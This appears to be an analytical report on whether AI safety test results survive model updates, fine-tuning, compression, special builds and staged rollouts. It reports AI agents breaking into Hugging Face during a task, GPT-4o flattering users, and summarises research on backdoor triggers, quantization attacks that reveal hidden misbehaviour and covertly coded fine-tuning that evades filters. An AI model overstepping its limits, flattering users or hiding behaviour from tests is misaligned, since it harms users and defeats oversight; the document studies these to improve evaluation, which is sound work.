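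The gains on mental health and emotional dependence probably overstate the improvement in ordinary use. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly, and almost any different model would have done somewhat better. The share of unacceptable answers fell by 90% and 95% on the two tests, whereas OpenAI estimated that the update reduced such answers by 65–80% in general. Even that smaller reduction is a very large change for a model whose name did not change.

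OpenAI announced the update on the day it began, so it was not a silent update in ChatGPT, but it did not publish the scores until 27 October. For the 24 days in between, anyone looking for test results on GPT-5 Instant would have found figures for a version that OpenAI was replacing or had already replaced. The old figures would have made the model look more dangerous than it was, but readers had no way to know that.

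### Three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant

The system card for the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 gives a longer series. OpenAI reports scores for the original GPT-5.5 Instant, for its May and June updates, and for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol that succeeded it for paying users. The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers:

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
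|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 83.6 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 91.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 82.9 | 99.1 | 93.9 | 92.2 |
| Gore | 60.4 | 79.7 | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| Self-harm, final reply only | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| Self-harm, every reply in a simulated conversation | 83.9 | 85.2 | 96.7 | 90.1 |
| Extremism | 92.5 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 90.6 |
| Hate | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 98.2 |

The largest changes came with an update that OpenAI had not presented as a safety update. The 28 May release notes describe better style and quality, including easier reading and fewer bullet points, but the share of unacceptable answers about sexual content also fell from 16.4% to 1.1%. The update may have reversed an earlier decline, because the original GPT-5.5 Instant had scored worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on sexual content and gore. Someone who read only the release notes would have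 had no reason to rerun tests in those two categories.

The June update changed replies about self-harm the most. In simulated conversations, the share of unacceptable replies fell from 14.8% to 3.3%, so the May results would have overstated the June version's failure rate more than fourfold. The share rose to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant increase that did not appear in OpenAI's online experiments. Scores for gore and sexual content also fell significantly between June and August, and OpenAI relies on a filter outside the model to keep graphic erotic content from users. The tests used deliberately difficult prompts and no such filters, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary users see a bad answer.

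Some of the changes in the table mean very little. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, but the extremism scores of 94.3%, 92.5% and 90.6% match 50, 49 and 48 acceptable answers out of 53, and the hate scores fit a set of 57 prompts. If those are the real numbers, the fall in the extremism score from June to August and the fall in the hate score from May to June each come from two answers. Tests of this size can detect the collapse of a safeguard, but they will usually miss a decline of a few points, so a finding of "no significant difference" on 53 prompts doesn't rule out such a decline.

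Other scores barely changed between versions with the same name. On questions about eating disorders from users under 18, the three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 63.7%, 65.7% and 63.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 80.8%.

### From one model to its successor

Users have reason to expect different behaviour from a model with a new name, but they can't assume it will be safer. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, collected 726 attacks from 26 professional red teamers. Half used only text, and half combined text with an image. They tried the attacks on four models and later on their successors, and annotators rated how harmful the answers were. An attack counted as successful if it produced any harmful content.

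| Older and newer model | Successful attacks, older | Successful attacks, newer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

The average for the GPT models combines two opposite changes. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the success rate of attacks with images rose from 9% to 27%, while the success rate of attacks with text alone fell from 30% to 26%. A company that tested only text attacks would have concluded that the newer model was slightly safer.

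Different people rated the two generations, 17 for the older models and 12 for the newer ones. Stricter rating by the second group can't alone explain the results, because it would have made all four successors look worse, and two of them looked better. A bigger complication is that the GPT and Claude models refused outright less often. A model that answers the harmless part of a request gives annotators more text to mark as mildly harmful than one that declines altogether, so the doubling for Claude may not mean that attackers got twice as much real help.

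Ford and colleagues also give conflicting success rates for text attacks on GPT-4o, about 4% in the main text and 30% in the appendix. The changes they report between generations match the appendix, which is the source of the figures here. The conflict makes the exact sizes of those changes less trustworthy.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built *DelusionEval*, a test based on real episodes in which chatbot users came to psychological harm. They found that harmful responses became much more common in longer conversations, and that newer or larger models did not consistently show less of the behaviour linked to delusions. The improvement that Kirgis and colleagues measured from GPT-4o to GPT-5 may therefore not be repeated with every new model.

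### A dated snapshot that seemed to change

Customers pin a dated snapshot to avoid unannounced changes in a model's behaviour. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, claims that OpenAI's snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` changed without notice between May and June 2026. If this were true, it would undermine customers' main protection against such changes.

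The experiment measured GPT-4o's preferences as a judge of other models' work, which are only distantly related to safety. A DeepSeek model answered questions using one of eleven strategies, such as working step by step or citing evidence. GPT-4o compared each answer with one written under a fixed strategy, and software gave more weight to the strategies that won. Liu then calculated how much earlier practice on text tasks changed the software's later weights for visual tasks. A result of 0 means no effect, and Liu calls anything above 0.5 strong. Eight runs in May averaged 1.18, but eight runs in June, with the same procedure and snapshot identifier, all gave exactly 0. Liu concluded that an unannounced update was the only plausible explanation.

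Liu's later results make that hard to believe. On 27 June, five more runs with the same identifier averaged 1.25, and none gave 0. The strong effect had returned, so OpenAI would have had to change the snapshot and then change it back within a few weeks. A simpler possibility is that api2d, the intermediary that handled the May and June requests, substituted a different model or failed to return usable answers. The later requests went through another service, DMXAPI.

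The exact zeros also look more like a technical fault than a change in the judge's preferences. The software chose strategies at random, so even a judge with new preferences should have produced slightly different weights in each run. Eight exact zeros would be expected if the comparisons had failed and the software had stopped adjusting the weights. Another GPT-4o run also scored zero, and Liu excluded it as a "data artifact". Liu describes the obvious check, a replication on OpenAI's official API, as completed in one part of the paper and as not attempted in another. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored OpenAI's endpoints for four months and found no changes. Together, this evidence leaves little reason to think that the snapshot changed.

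The experiment does point to a difficulty in comparing versions. If a model grades the answers and that grader changes between two tests, the scores can move even though the tested version has stayed the same. Kirgis and colleagues used a model as one of their graders, and OpenAI uses models for most of its safety scores. Liu recommends recording the grader's version and using graders from at least two model families. A tester who keeps the old answers can also have the current grader score them again along with the new ones, which shows how much of any difference in scores comes from the grader.

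## Do customised builds keep the safety of the original?

A customised build is a version of a model altered for a particular customer or purpose. Whether the original safety results still apply depends mostly on the alteration. Training on new examples changes the weights and can unintentionally remove refusals. Moderate compression usually does much less damage. Some builds for vetted users answer dangerous requests by design. A host can also make a model stricter than the version its developer tested by adding a content filter.

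### Fine-tuning on harmless data

A company that wants a model to write like its support staff can fine-tune it, which means training it further on the company's own examples. Each example pairs a prompt with a good answer, and training adjusts the model's weights to make such answers more likely. The developer ran its refusal tests on the weights before this adjustment.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed how easily fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model, sent each 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most of the instructions.

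The results for Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, matter more to ordinary customers. After one pass of training on this data, the share of harmful instructions that got a fully harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2.

One explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues found that a model that has begun to comply tends to keep complying, and that fine-tuning changes the probabilities of the opening tokens most.

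Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, so the odds of refusing are 99 to 1. A company then fine-tunes it on thousands of helpful answers, which multiplies the odds of answering by 55. The odds of refusing fall to 1.8 to 1, so the model refuses 64% of the time. The company would see no difference on its own questions, because the model already answered nearly all of them.

The topic of the training data is a poor guide to how much it will weaken a model's safety. *What Is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) searched harmless datasets for the examples most likely to weaken a model's refusals. After training on 100 of these, a small Llama 2 model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after training on 100 random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists or maths problems, which few people would think to check for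 safety.

These experiments used mostly small models that are now old, so the percentages probably don't predict well how a model released in 2026 would behave. But the experiments do show that a tuned model may not keep the original's refusal score, even when the people tuning it mean no harm and use clean data.

### Misconduct that spreads from narrow training

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects unrelated to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, the tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave none.

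In a control experiment, the user in each training example asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples learned to write the same flawed code but did not become broadly misaligned. This suggests that the apparent intent behind the examples mattered more than their content. In another variant, the training examples contained flawed code only when the prompt included a particular trigger. The resulting model misbehaved when the trigger was present and otherwise seemed normal, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the problem.

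Kaplan's experiment with medical advice revealed a similar blind spot for companies that check a tuned model only in its default reasoning setting.

The damage may be fairly easy to repair once somebody notices it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers restored good behaviour by training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples.

Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's answers, carries a different risk because the small model learns mainly what those answers demonstrate. If a company collects only helpful answers about tax, the small model gets no examples of refusing to help make a bomb. The large model's refusal score is then weak evidence of how the small model will respond to such requests.

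A model can also pass on traits through training data in which a person would not see them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect did not carry over between models built on different base models, so it is probably a bigger concern when a company trains successive builds of one model than when it distils a model into an unrelated one.

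### Compression

If the original model is almost as likely to begin its reply with "Sure" as with "I" (as in "I can't help"), rounding errors from quantization could turn a refusal into an answer, or an answer into a refusal. Requests that the original model refuses firmly should be much less affected.

Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, compared three models before and after compression on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and resistance to adversarial prompts. Versions with weights rounded to four bits largely kept the originals' results, while three-bit versions were significantly worse. Pruning half of the weights, which means deleting them, also made results significantly worse.

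Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported less reassuring results in *Q-resafe*, which focuses on whether compressed models comply with harmful requests. They found that common compression methods could weaken refusals, and that the results also depended on the calibration data, the sample texts that some methods run through the model to decide how to round its weights. "Four-bit" therefore doesn't fully describe a build, since two hosts can compress the same model to four bits by different methods and get different refusal rates.

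An attacker can also exploit the rounding. In the four-bit example given earlier, every weight between about 0.22 and 0.31 becomes 0.25. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) trained a model to misbehave and worked out the range of values that would round to each of its compressed weights. They then retrained the full-precision model to behave well while keeping every weight within its range. Tests of the full-precision model would have shown good behaviour, but compressing it brought the bad behaviour back. They used this method to make compressed models write insecure code, among other things. The attack requires a malicious publisher, so it is mainly a danger for people who download models from unfamiliar sources.

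Customers are unlikely to notice compression from ordinary conversations, since software that Cai and colleagues trained to recognise writing style couldn't detect it, although similar software could tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time.

This result doesn't show that the compressed models were equally safe, because the prompts were ordinary chat messages. Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful and compression lowers the refusal rate for such messages from 99% to 90%. The number of harmful answers would increase tenfold, from one to ten per 100,000 messages, but software that compares writing styles would almost certainly miss the nine answers that changed.

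### Builds for vetted users

Developers also deliberately make some builds less restrictive. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two kinds for people who defend computer systems. Daybreak Blue gives approved users GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI has trained for security research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it built from Sol.

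OpenAI measured how often each version would respond to advanced requests, such as ones about bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together:

| Version | What OpenAI changed | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Removed outer safeguards | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Trained an older model for security work | 57.3% |
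| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Trained Sol for security work | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference on this test, because Sol's own training still led it to refuse. In one of OpenAI's examples, only GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to a request for a complete tool to get round a Mac's password prompts and decrypt the browser's cookies. The test covers the most sensitive requests, so Daybreak Blue may make a much bigger difference to routine defensive work, which the outer safeguards sometimes block by mistake.

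A refusal score for Sol is therefore a reasonable guide to how Sol behaves on Daybreak Blue, at least for requests like these, but not to how GPT-5.6-Cyber behaves. Sol's capability scores don't reliably predict GPT-5.6-Cyber's either. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter and less detailed reports. On a harder exploitation test, Sol did best with a limit of 300 turns, though its lead shrank when the limit was 600.

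OpenAI tested GPT-5.6-Cyber's hacking abilities before the launch and rated them "High", the same as Sol's and below "Critical", the top tier in its risk framework. But it released the build on 10 August without a system card, promising to publish one "at a later date", so the first customers had to rely on the summary in the announcement.

Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, launched on 5 November with a card. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model that looks for exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers set. Such limits had become a pressing concern in July, when agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into the AI company Hugging Face while pursuing an assigned task. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.

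*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes a test that OpenAI built for GPT-6 Cyber, based partly on that incident. The model gets a hard task in an environment full of other services that are deliberately easy to break into, and attacking any of them counts as a violation. GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07% of graded runs and GPT-5.6-Cyber in 5.51%. Neither model had special safety instructions in these runs. When OpenAI added such instructions, it saw no violations by GPT-6 Cyber.

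The last result is weak evidence that the instructions helped. A rate of 0.07% requires at least about 1,330 runs, since one violation in fewer runs would round to a higher figure. If OpenAI also did 1,330 runs with the instructions and saw no violations, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/1,330, or about 0.2%. Unless it did many more runs than that, the test can't show whether the instructions made a difference.

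The comparison with GPT-5.6-Cyber shows that a specialised build can be very willing to help with dangerous work and still keep reliably to its assigned targets. A refusal test measures only the willingness. The comparison does not show how GPT-6 Cyber differs from GPT-6 Astra, the general model OpenAI built it from, because GPT-5.6-Cyber was built from a different model, Sol.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most hacking tasks. Riley reports that the security lab Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. OpenAI rates both as "Critical", so the disagreement does not affect the risk category.

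### What the cards for special builds leave out

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind models are for biology and drug research. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI made the June 2026 version by training GPT-5.5 further on life sciences data. It trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, but still to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI also left out the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its main models, and relied mainly on vetting customers and on monitoring that can lead it to restrict or revoke their access.

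The biology tests were new and fairly thorough. They included 108 questions about errors in published laboratory protocols and 156 about errors in unpublished ones. The specialised model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every dangerous-capability test in biology and chemistry except one on virology. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses about ten times as much computation per answer, and it beat GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in some areas.

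OpenAI published no new results for GPT-Rosalind-5.5's refusals or other conduct outside biology. It reasoned that the model's abilities there were comparable to GPT-5.5's and that the model had received the same safety training. The comparison of abilities is plausible, but the fine-tuning experiments suggest that safety training does not always survive later training on harmless data. GPT-5.5's scores are more likely to hold if OpenAI repeated the safety training after adding the biology data than if the new model inherited it, and the card does not make clear which happened. OpenAI could have tested whether the refusal scores still hold by running a few hundred standard refusal prompts and publishing the results.

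OpenAI also relied on the assessment of GPT-5.5 for AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. The argument is stronger here because extra training on biology is unlikely to make a model much better at AI research.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, has separate entries for biology, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and safeguards. It replaces the earlier tests on protein binding and DNA design with four new biology tests, including one on how coronaviruses enter cells. Newer tests can be harder and more relevant, but they make successive specialised builds more difficult to compare.

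Anthropic avoided some of these problems by using the same weights for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and varying only the safeguards. But this means it can't make Mythos more willing to help than its training allows, and OpenAI's security customers had complained about refusals that came from training in GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Someone looking for results on a special build has to know that it exists and find the right document. OpenAI, for example, lists GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-Rosalind-6 separately from the models they resemble. Someone who read only the GPT-6 Astra card would learn little about GPT-6 Cyber, which some security teams use every day.

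### Filters and instructions added later

A host can make a model stricter. For example, the default filters on Microsoft's Azure service check both prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and block anything above a set severity level.

Suppose a service gets a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The model gives harmful answers to 2% of those, or 20. The filter catches 80% of these answers, so four get through. If it also wrongly blocks 0.5% of the time when a request is harmless, it blocks about 5,000 harmless requests. Many companies would accept that trade-off, but a charity that supports people who self-harm might not, since its clients' messages would be among the most likely to trigger the filter.

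The filter would help less than this if it failed on the same requests as the model. A cleverly disguised question that gets past one may well get past the other. Microsoft also lets customers adjust the filters, and approved customers can turn them off, so "GPT on Azure" can mean more than one configuration.

A company's system prompt can make a model safer, as Anthropic's does in claude.ai, or less safe, as the one encouraging misuse did in xAI's tests of Grok 4.20. Few businesses would write a malicious prompt, but many might tell a model never to turn a customer away, and a refusal test run without that instruction would not show its effect.

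### Who can test a private build

Outside researchers usually can't test a private build because they have no access to it. AWS's *Daybreak Red*, the page for GPT-5.6 Cyber on Amazon's Bedrock service, requires customers to enrol in OpenAI's trusted-access programme first and then request access from Amazon. For a model that a bank has tuned for its own staff, there may be no way for an outsider to apply at all. Testing is then up to the developer, the host and the customer, none of whom has the full picture:

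| Tester | What it has | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The original weights, earlier test results, and any tuned weights on its own service | The customer's documents, users and working practices |
| Host | The files, precision and filters in service | The developer's unpublished tests and the customer's purpose |
| Customer | Its own training examples, instructions and typical requests | Closed weights, hidden classifiers and often the precision |

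The developer is usually best placed to compare the tuned model with the original, because it can run the same tests on both. But it may not know, for example, that a hospital has connected the model to patient records, or that staff treat its suggestions as instructions. If the developer has published the weights, it may not even know the build exists, and it can't recall the copies.

A host such as Amazon can check that it is running the intended model files, and can measure how often the model refuses requests with the host's filters on and off. But if the developer keeps its most dangerous test questions secret, as it often should, the host can't repeat those tests.

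The customer can write the most realistic tests, but it may have nobody who knows how to test whether the model would help with weapons or cyberattacks. If the customer changes the model enough, it can become the model's legal provider in the EU, with the duties that brings but no access to a closed model's weights. It would be sensible for the developer to run its standard tests on the tuned model and for the customer to test the whole product with its own prompts, documents and tools.

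### Screening data and testing the result

Developers that sell fine-tuning can screen the training data first. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, it checked customers' examples with its moderation software and GPT-4. Qi, Zeng and colleagues got past this kind of check with ten examples that contained nothing harmful but taught the model to be absolutely obedient. The tuned model then complied with most harmful instructions. Screening also can't prevent the accidental damage to safety from ordinary data, because that data contains nothing harmful to detect.

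Testing the tuned model can catch that damage, and even a small test can detect a large loss of safety. If a model gives harmful answers to 16% of harmful prompts, as Llama 2 did after training on Alpaca, the chance that 50 independent prompts produce no harmful answers is 0.84⁵⁰, or about one in 6,000. The prompts should cover subjects far from the training data, since a model tuned on tax questions may have become more likely to give harmful answers about weapons. The tester should also use the precision, system prompt and reasoning settings that customers will get.

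Deliberate attacks are much harder to find this way. Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, taught GPT-4 a secret code using harmless text, then trained it on harmful questions and answers written in that code. The model followed coded harmful instructions 99% of the time but passed ordinary safety tests in plain English. The training data looked innocuous, and filters on the model's inputs and outputs didn't detect the coded text.

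Companies can reduce accidental damage by mixing examples of good refusals into their training data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that this helped but did not fully restore the original model's safety. Keeping the developer's outer classifiers in place also helps, because fine-tuning the model does not change them.

Developers have to check users more carefully when a build is meant to answer dangerous questions. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extended GPT-Rosalind access to vetted developers and US government partners. For Daybreak, OpenAI verifies identities and monitors use, and from September it required individual account holders to have hardware security keys, which make a stolen password much less useful. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved networks. Approved users can still misuse the models, so OpenAI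 needs monitoring to catch what the vetting missed.

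## What do staged rollouts catch, and what do they miss?

Staged rollouts catch common faults that a company already measures, such as crashes and slow replies, often within minutes. They are much worse at catching rare harms, and they can't catch harms that nobody measures. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of three incidents in which faulty changes to ChatGPT and Claude got past their checks.

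### Expose a few users, compare, then widen

The operator sends perhaps 5% of traffic to the new version, called the canary, keeps the rest on the old version as a control, and compares the two over the same period. If the canary has far more errors, the operator withdraws the update. If the results are similar, the operator moves more traffic to the new version.

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from a handbook on running large services, gives the example of a release that fails on 20% of requests. If 5% of traffic goes to it, the overall error rate rises by one percentage point. This limits the damage but makes the fault easy to miss in the overall figures, so the operator has to count errors separately for each version. Google also warns against replacing the old version for everyone and comparing results before and after. If the switch happens on a Monday, the comparison mixes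 the effect of the update with the difference between a weekend and a working day.

A small first stage limits the harm from an obvious fault, but a larger stage is better for finding a subtle fault. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, explain that the variance of the comparison is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of traffic on the new version. This is about 21 when q is 5% and 4 when q is 50%, so an even split needs about a fifth as much total traffic to measure an effect with the same precision.

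A slower rollout is therefore not always safer. In an example from LinkedIn, an update that cuts revenue by 1% goes undetected after two weeks at 10% of traffic, which exposes as many people as 1.4 days of full release. Splitting traffic evenly between the old and new versions would detect the loss in two days and expose as many people as one day of full release.

Canaries can detect a fault quickly when it is common and easy to count. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a canary at Netflix that took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing on some devices. Another took about 65 seconds to detect a small increase in the wait before a video starts. Netflix's previous method would have taken half an hour or more.

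In the older method, Netflix engineers repeated an ordinary significance test as data came in. Such a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if run once, but about a 19% chance if run ten times as the data accumulate. The newer tests keep the false alarm rate fixed however often engineers check the data. They still take longer to reach a result when events are rare, as with a device that few people own.

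Even for ordinary software, canary releases prevent only some incidents. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports an estimate by the navigation app Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those users would notice.

A canary release should catch crashes and slowdowns in a chatbot as quickly as in any other service. But a harmful conversation often looks normal in the monitoring data, because the reply arrives on time and the user may even give it a thumbs-up.

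### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025, and by the next day it had reached everyone who used that model in the app. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's total audience at 500 million people a week. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

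The final rollout took only about a day, so OpenAI had to find any subtle problem beforehand. Its offline tests generally looked good. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many candidate versions and tried a handful of them in A/B tests. The best performer was a version called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

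The last check was a trial by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and good metrics, and it released HH.

None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly checked for harm by malicious users, but this update could harm people who had asked for nothing dangerous. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process.

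The A/B test was also a poor independent check because OpenAI judged the model partly by the same kind of user ratings it had trained on. The training included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable answers. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings will make a model more flattering, and the flattery will register as an improvement in the A/B test.

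Later evidence from another company's product suggests this problem is not unique to GPT-4o. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", which includes encouraging a user's belief that others are persecuting them. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of this potential.

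OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and decided by Sunday that it was unacceptable. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April, it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG for its gains in maths, science and coding. If GG was also the control in the A/B test, which seems likely, the test compared a sycophantic version with a more sycophantic one. Such a test can show that an update makes things worse, but not that the old version was acceptable. This is one reason Google recommends checking a canary against fixed standards as well as against the control.

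The flattering update was live for less than a week, so it can't explain most of the harm that people later linked to ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. They describe the app as an echo chamber for some users throughout the spring and summer, long after the update was removed.

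OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It had not announced the April update properly because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to explain even small updates in future. It had done at least part of this by August, when it was measuring sycophancy in both its offline tests and its A/B tests of GPT-5.

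### Three serving faults in Claude, August and September 2025

*A postmortem of three recent issues* describes Anthropic's first incident, in which three faults occurred in the software and servers that run Claude. No new model was involved. The company serves Claude on three kinds of chip and also sells it through Amazon and Google, so each fault affected different customers.

The first began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could read a million tokens at once, and its router started sending some ordinary requests to the servers set up for that version. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

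The share of people affected was larger. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google Cloud it stayed below 0.0004%.

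The second fault, a misconfiguration on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might get an answer with a Thai greeting in the middle, and code sometimes had obvious syntax errors.

The third came from a change to the code that picks each token, which Anthropic dates to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another. Claude's software used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, that method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug. Anthropic removed the workaround because engineers believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

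The repairs reached different models and platforms on different dates:

| Fault | Models | End of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | Repair began on 4 September; complete on Anthropic's own platforms and Google Cloud by 16 September; still under way on Amazon Bedrock when the postmortem appeared |
| Nonsensical tokens | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 28 August |
| Nonsensical tokens | Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
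| Errors in choosing tokens | Haiku 3.5 | 4 September |
| Errors in choosing tokens | Opus 3 (probable) | 12 September |

Anthropic also undid the third change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it couldn't reproduce the bug there.

Anthropic's understanding of the incident changed over time. In an early notice, quoted by Willison, the company reported a 56.5-hour fault in Opus 4.1 and said it had just found the same problem in Opus 4.0. On 9 September, it listed two faults in its status log for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), and described both as resolved. Three days later, it added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second. Its postmortem on 17 September described three faults, and the fix for the first had still not reached all of Bedrock.

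Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try out changes, and deploys to canary groups first. The evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Engineers had trouble finding examples of the problem because privacy rules limited which conversations they could read. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the company did not immediately connect them with a routine traffic change.

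A fault that affects 0.8% of requests is very hard to detect in an average. Suppose Claude gives a good answer 90% of the time normally, but only 80% of the time on the wrong server. Misrouting 0.8% of requests then lowers the average by 0.08 percentage points. Anthropic would have to grade about 870,000 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At the peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted, it would need about 2,300. If it graded answers from the long-context servers separately, about 70 would be enough.

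Anthropic said it would develop evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, run them continuously on the servers customers use, and build tools to investigate complaints without compromising privacy. It also added a check for unexpected characters. Testing the live servers would probably have helped most with the misrouting, since a test on a correctly configured server could not have revealed it.

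### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

The second Anthropic incident affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three unrelated changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. The company's tests had shown slightly worse results but much faster answers. Users could change the setting back, but most kept the default, and many complained that Claude seemed less intelligent. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. The tests had detected the loss of quality, but the company misjudged how much its customers would mind.

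The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug made the deletion repeat on every later turn. Claude kept working while losing its record of why it had chosen its approach, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

The third was a system prompt instruction, added on 16 April, for Claude to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer unless the task required more. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no harm. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

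Anthropic gave no percentages for the users affected, but the dates show why the complaints were so confusing:

| Period in 2026 | Less reasoning by default | Reasoning lost after a break | Word limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Yes | No | No |
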